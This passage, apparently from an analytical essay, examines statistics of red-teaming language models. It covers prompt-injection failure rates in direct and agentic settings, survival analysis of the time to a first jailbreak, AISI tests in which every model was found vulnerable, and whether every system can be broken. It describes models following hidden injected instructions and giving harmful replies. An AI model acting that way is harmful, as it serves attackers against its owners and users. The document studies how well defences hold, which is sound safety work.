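Failure rates also vary with the attacker's route into the system. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to make a model follow instructions that its owner or user didn't intend. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker. When the instructions were hidden in material that the model processed while acting as an agent, the average failure rate was 3.77 per cent, about 75 times as high. The attacks in the two tests differed, so the route may not explain the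 whole gap.

### Time to the first failure

Success rates don't show how long a tester has to keep trying. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, is designed to study the time until an event. In red teaming, the event is the model's first failure, and we can measure the "time" before it in hours, queries or dollars.

The average time needed to break a model is hard to estimate, mainly because some models don't fail before the budget runs out. Suppose a tester breaks one model after two hours and another after six, and gives up on a third after ten. The average is four hours if we leave out the third model, and six if we count it as breaking at ten hours. Both are too low, because the third model would have taken longer than ten hours, if it broke at all. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. If all three models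 have the same constant chance of breaking in each hour, the standard estimate of the average is the total testing time divided by the number of failures, which here is 18/2, or nine hours.

Timm and colleagues apply the same idea when they report the cost of breaking an unbroken model as more than $14,200 and mark it as right-censored. A leaderboard that left out unbroken models would make current systems look much cheaper to break than they are.

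Survival analysis also measures the hazard, which is the chance of a failure at the next step if none has occurred so far. The hazard is constant for independent random queries with a fixed failure rate.

In Franco's guided search, which had up to three steps per request, the hazard fell after the first step. Against Fable 5, the search succeeded on 247 requests in the first step, a hazard of about 3.2 per cent, and on 230 in the next two, where the hazard averaged 1.5 per cent per step. If the hazard had stayed at 3.2 per cent, the search would have succeeded on 9.2 per cent of requests after three steps, instead of the 6.1 per cent these counts give. The counts are approximate, because they don't match the number of successes the judges confirmed.

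The hazard, meaning the chance that the next try succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, can fall even if the attacker never gets worse, because the easiest requests succeed first and the hard ones remain. For example, suppose half of all requests succeed 20 per cent of the time on each try and the other half never succeed. Within 20 tries, 49 per cent of requests succeed, and no number of tries can raise the figure above 50 per cent. If every request instead had the average first-try success rate of 10 per cent, 88 per cent would succeed within 20 tries. A developer who extrapolates from the average one-try success rate may therefore overestimate how many requests a persistent attacker can get answered.

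Repeating an attack can still make it much more likely to succeed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* describes an early AISI test in which four models gave harmful answers in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when researchers tried the same attacks five times in a row. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 37 per cent success rate on each would be enough to reach 90 per cent over five tries.

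### Can every system be broken?

Many people infer from this record that testers can break any system. The evidence is strong for some versions of that claim and very weak for others.

Raconteur reports that AISI tested 22 models with 1.8 million attempts and found every model vulnerable. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a success rate of about 3.4 per cent. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 82,000, so a model that failed only once in 10,000 attempts would have failed about eight times. The failure of all 22 models therefore doesn't show that they were all easy to break.

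Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how far such a record can take us. Suppose we start with no idea what share of systems testers can break, and treat every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After n systems have all broken, the probability that the next k will all break too is

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1).

With n = 22, the next system breaks with probability 23/24, or about 96 per cent. The probability that the next 22 all break is 23/45, or about 51 per cent, and it falls toward zero as the number of future systems grows. So even a perfect record is good evidence that the next system will break, but not that all future ones will.

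The rule also assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones. AISI concentrates on leading general-purpose models, and developers train many of them in similar ways, so 22 models may amount to far fewer than 22 independent cases. They also don't represent all possible systems. A model that refuses everything or a program that only adds numbers would be a poor choice for a safeguards test, but testers would fail to break either one if refusals count as safe and the sums are right.

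The definition of breaking a system matters even more. Under Franco's definition, one harmful reply is enough, and a general-purpose model that has never given one would be remarkable. A universal jailbreak is much harder to find, and one that provides accurate help with a serious attack may be harder still. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers they obtained were accurate. Anthropic points out that developers and governments have no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. Without one, people can agree on the test results and still disagree about whether a model is broken.

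Judge error is unlikely to explain Franco's results, though it could in principle make a safe model look broken. When Franco required all five judges to agree, the success rate on Fable 5 fell from 2.7 to 0.8 per cent in the attacks common to all three models, which still leaves about 128 harmful replies. The judges could all make the same mistakes, and Franco didn't have people check the results on a large scale, but a sample read by hand showed no systematic overcounting.

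Unequal access is a more serious problem for the inference. AISI's testers had extensive grey-box access to GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI's used the public interface and found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's results show that the safeguards had weaknesses, but not that an ordinary user could find them. Franco didn't reproduce the filters and monitoring that companies may add to a finished product, and these would make real attacks harder.

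The public record is also incomplete. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers have no safe, reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies. Some successful attacks may therefore never become public, which would make systems look safer than they are. Failed attacks probably go unreported too, since a tester who finds nothing after a week has little to publish, and leaving them out makes systems look easier to break than they are.

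Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are only weak counterexamples, because they held against a fixed list of attacks, with a demanding definition of what counted as success for the attacker, and other testers broke both under different rules. Even so, the leaderboard is evidence that developers can block cheap, widely known attacks. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defences.

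That progress has changed the mind of Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* Davies is more cautious, and says his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. If both sides keep improving, testers could go on breaking every new system even as the cost rises beyond what most attackers can afford.

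A much better test of the inference would give skilled testers a large budget, adaptive methods and close access to a system that still answers ordinary requests. If several independent teams failed to find a universal jailbreak, that would be real evidence against the claim that testers can break every useful system. The leaderboard uses fixed attacks and public access, and wasn't designed to provide this kind of evidence.
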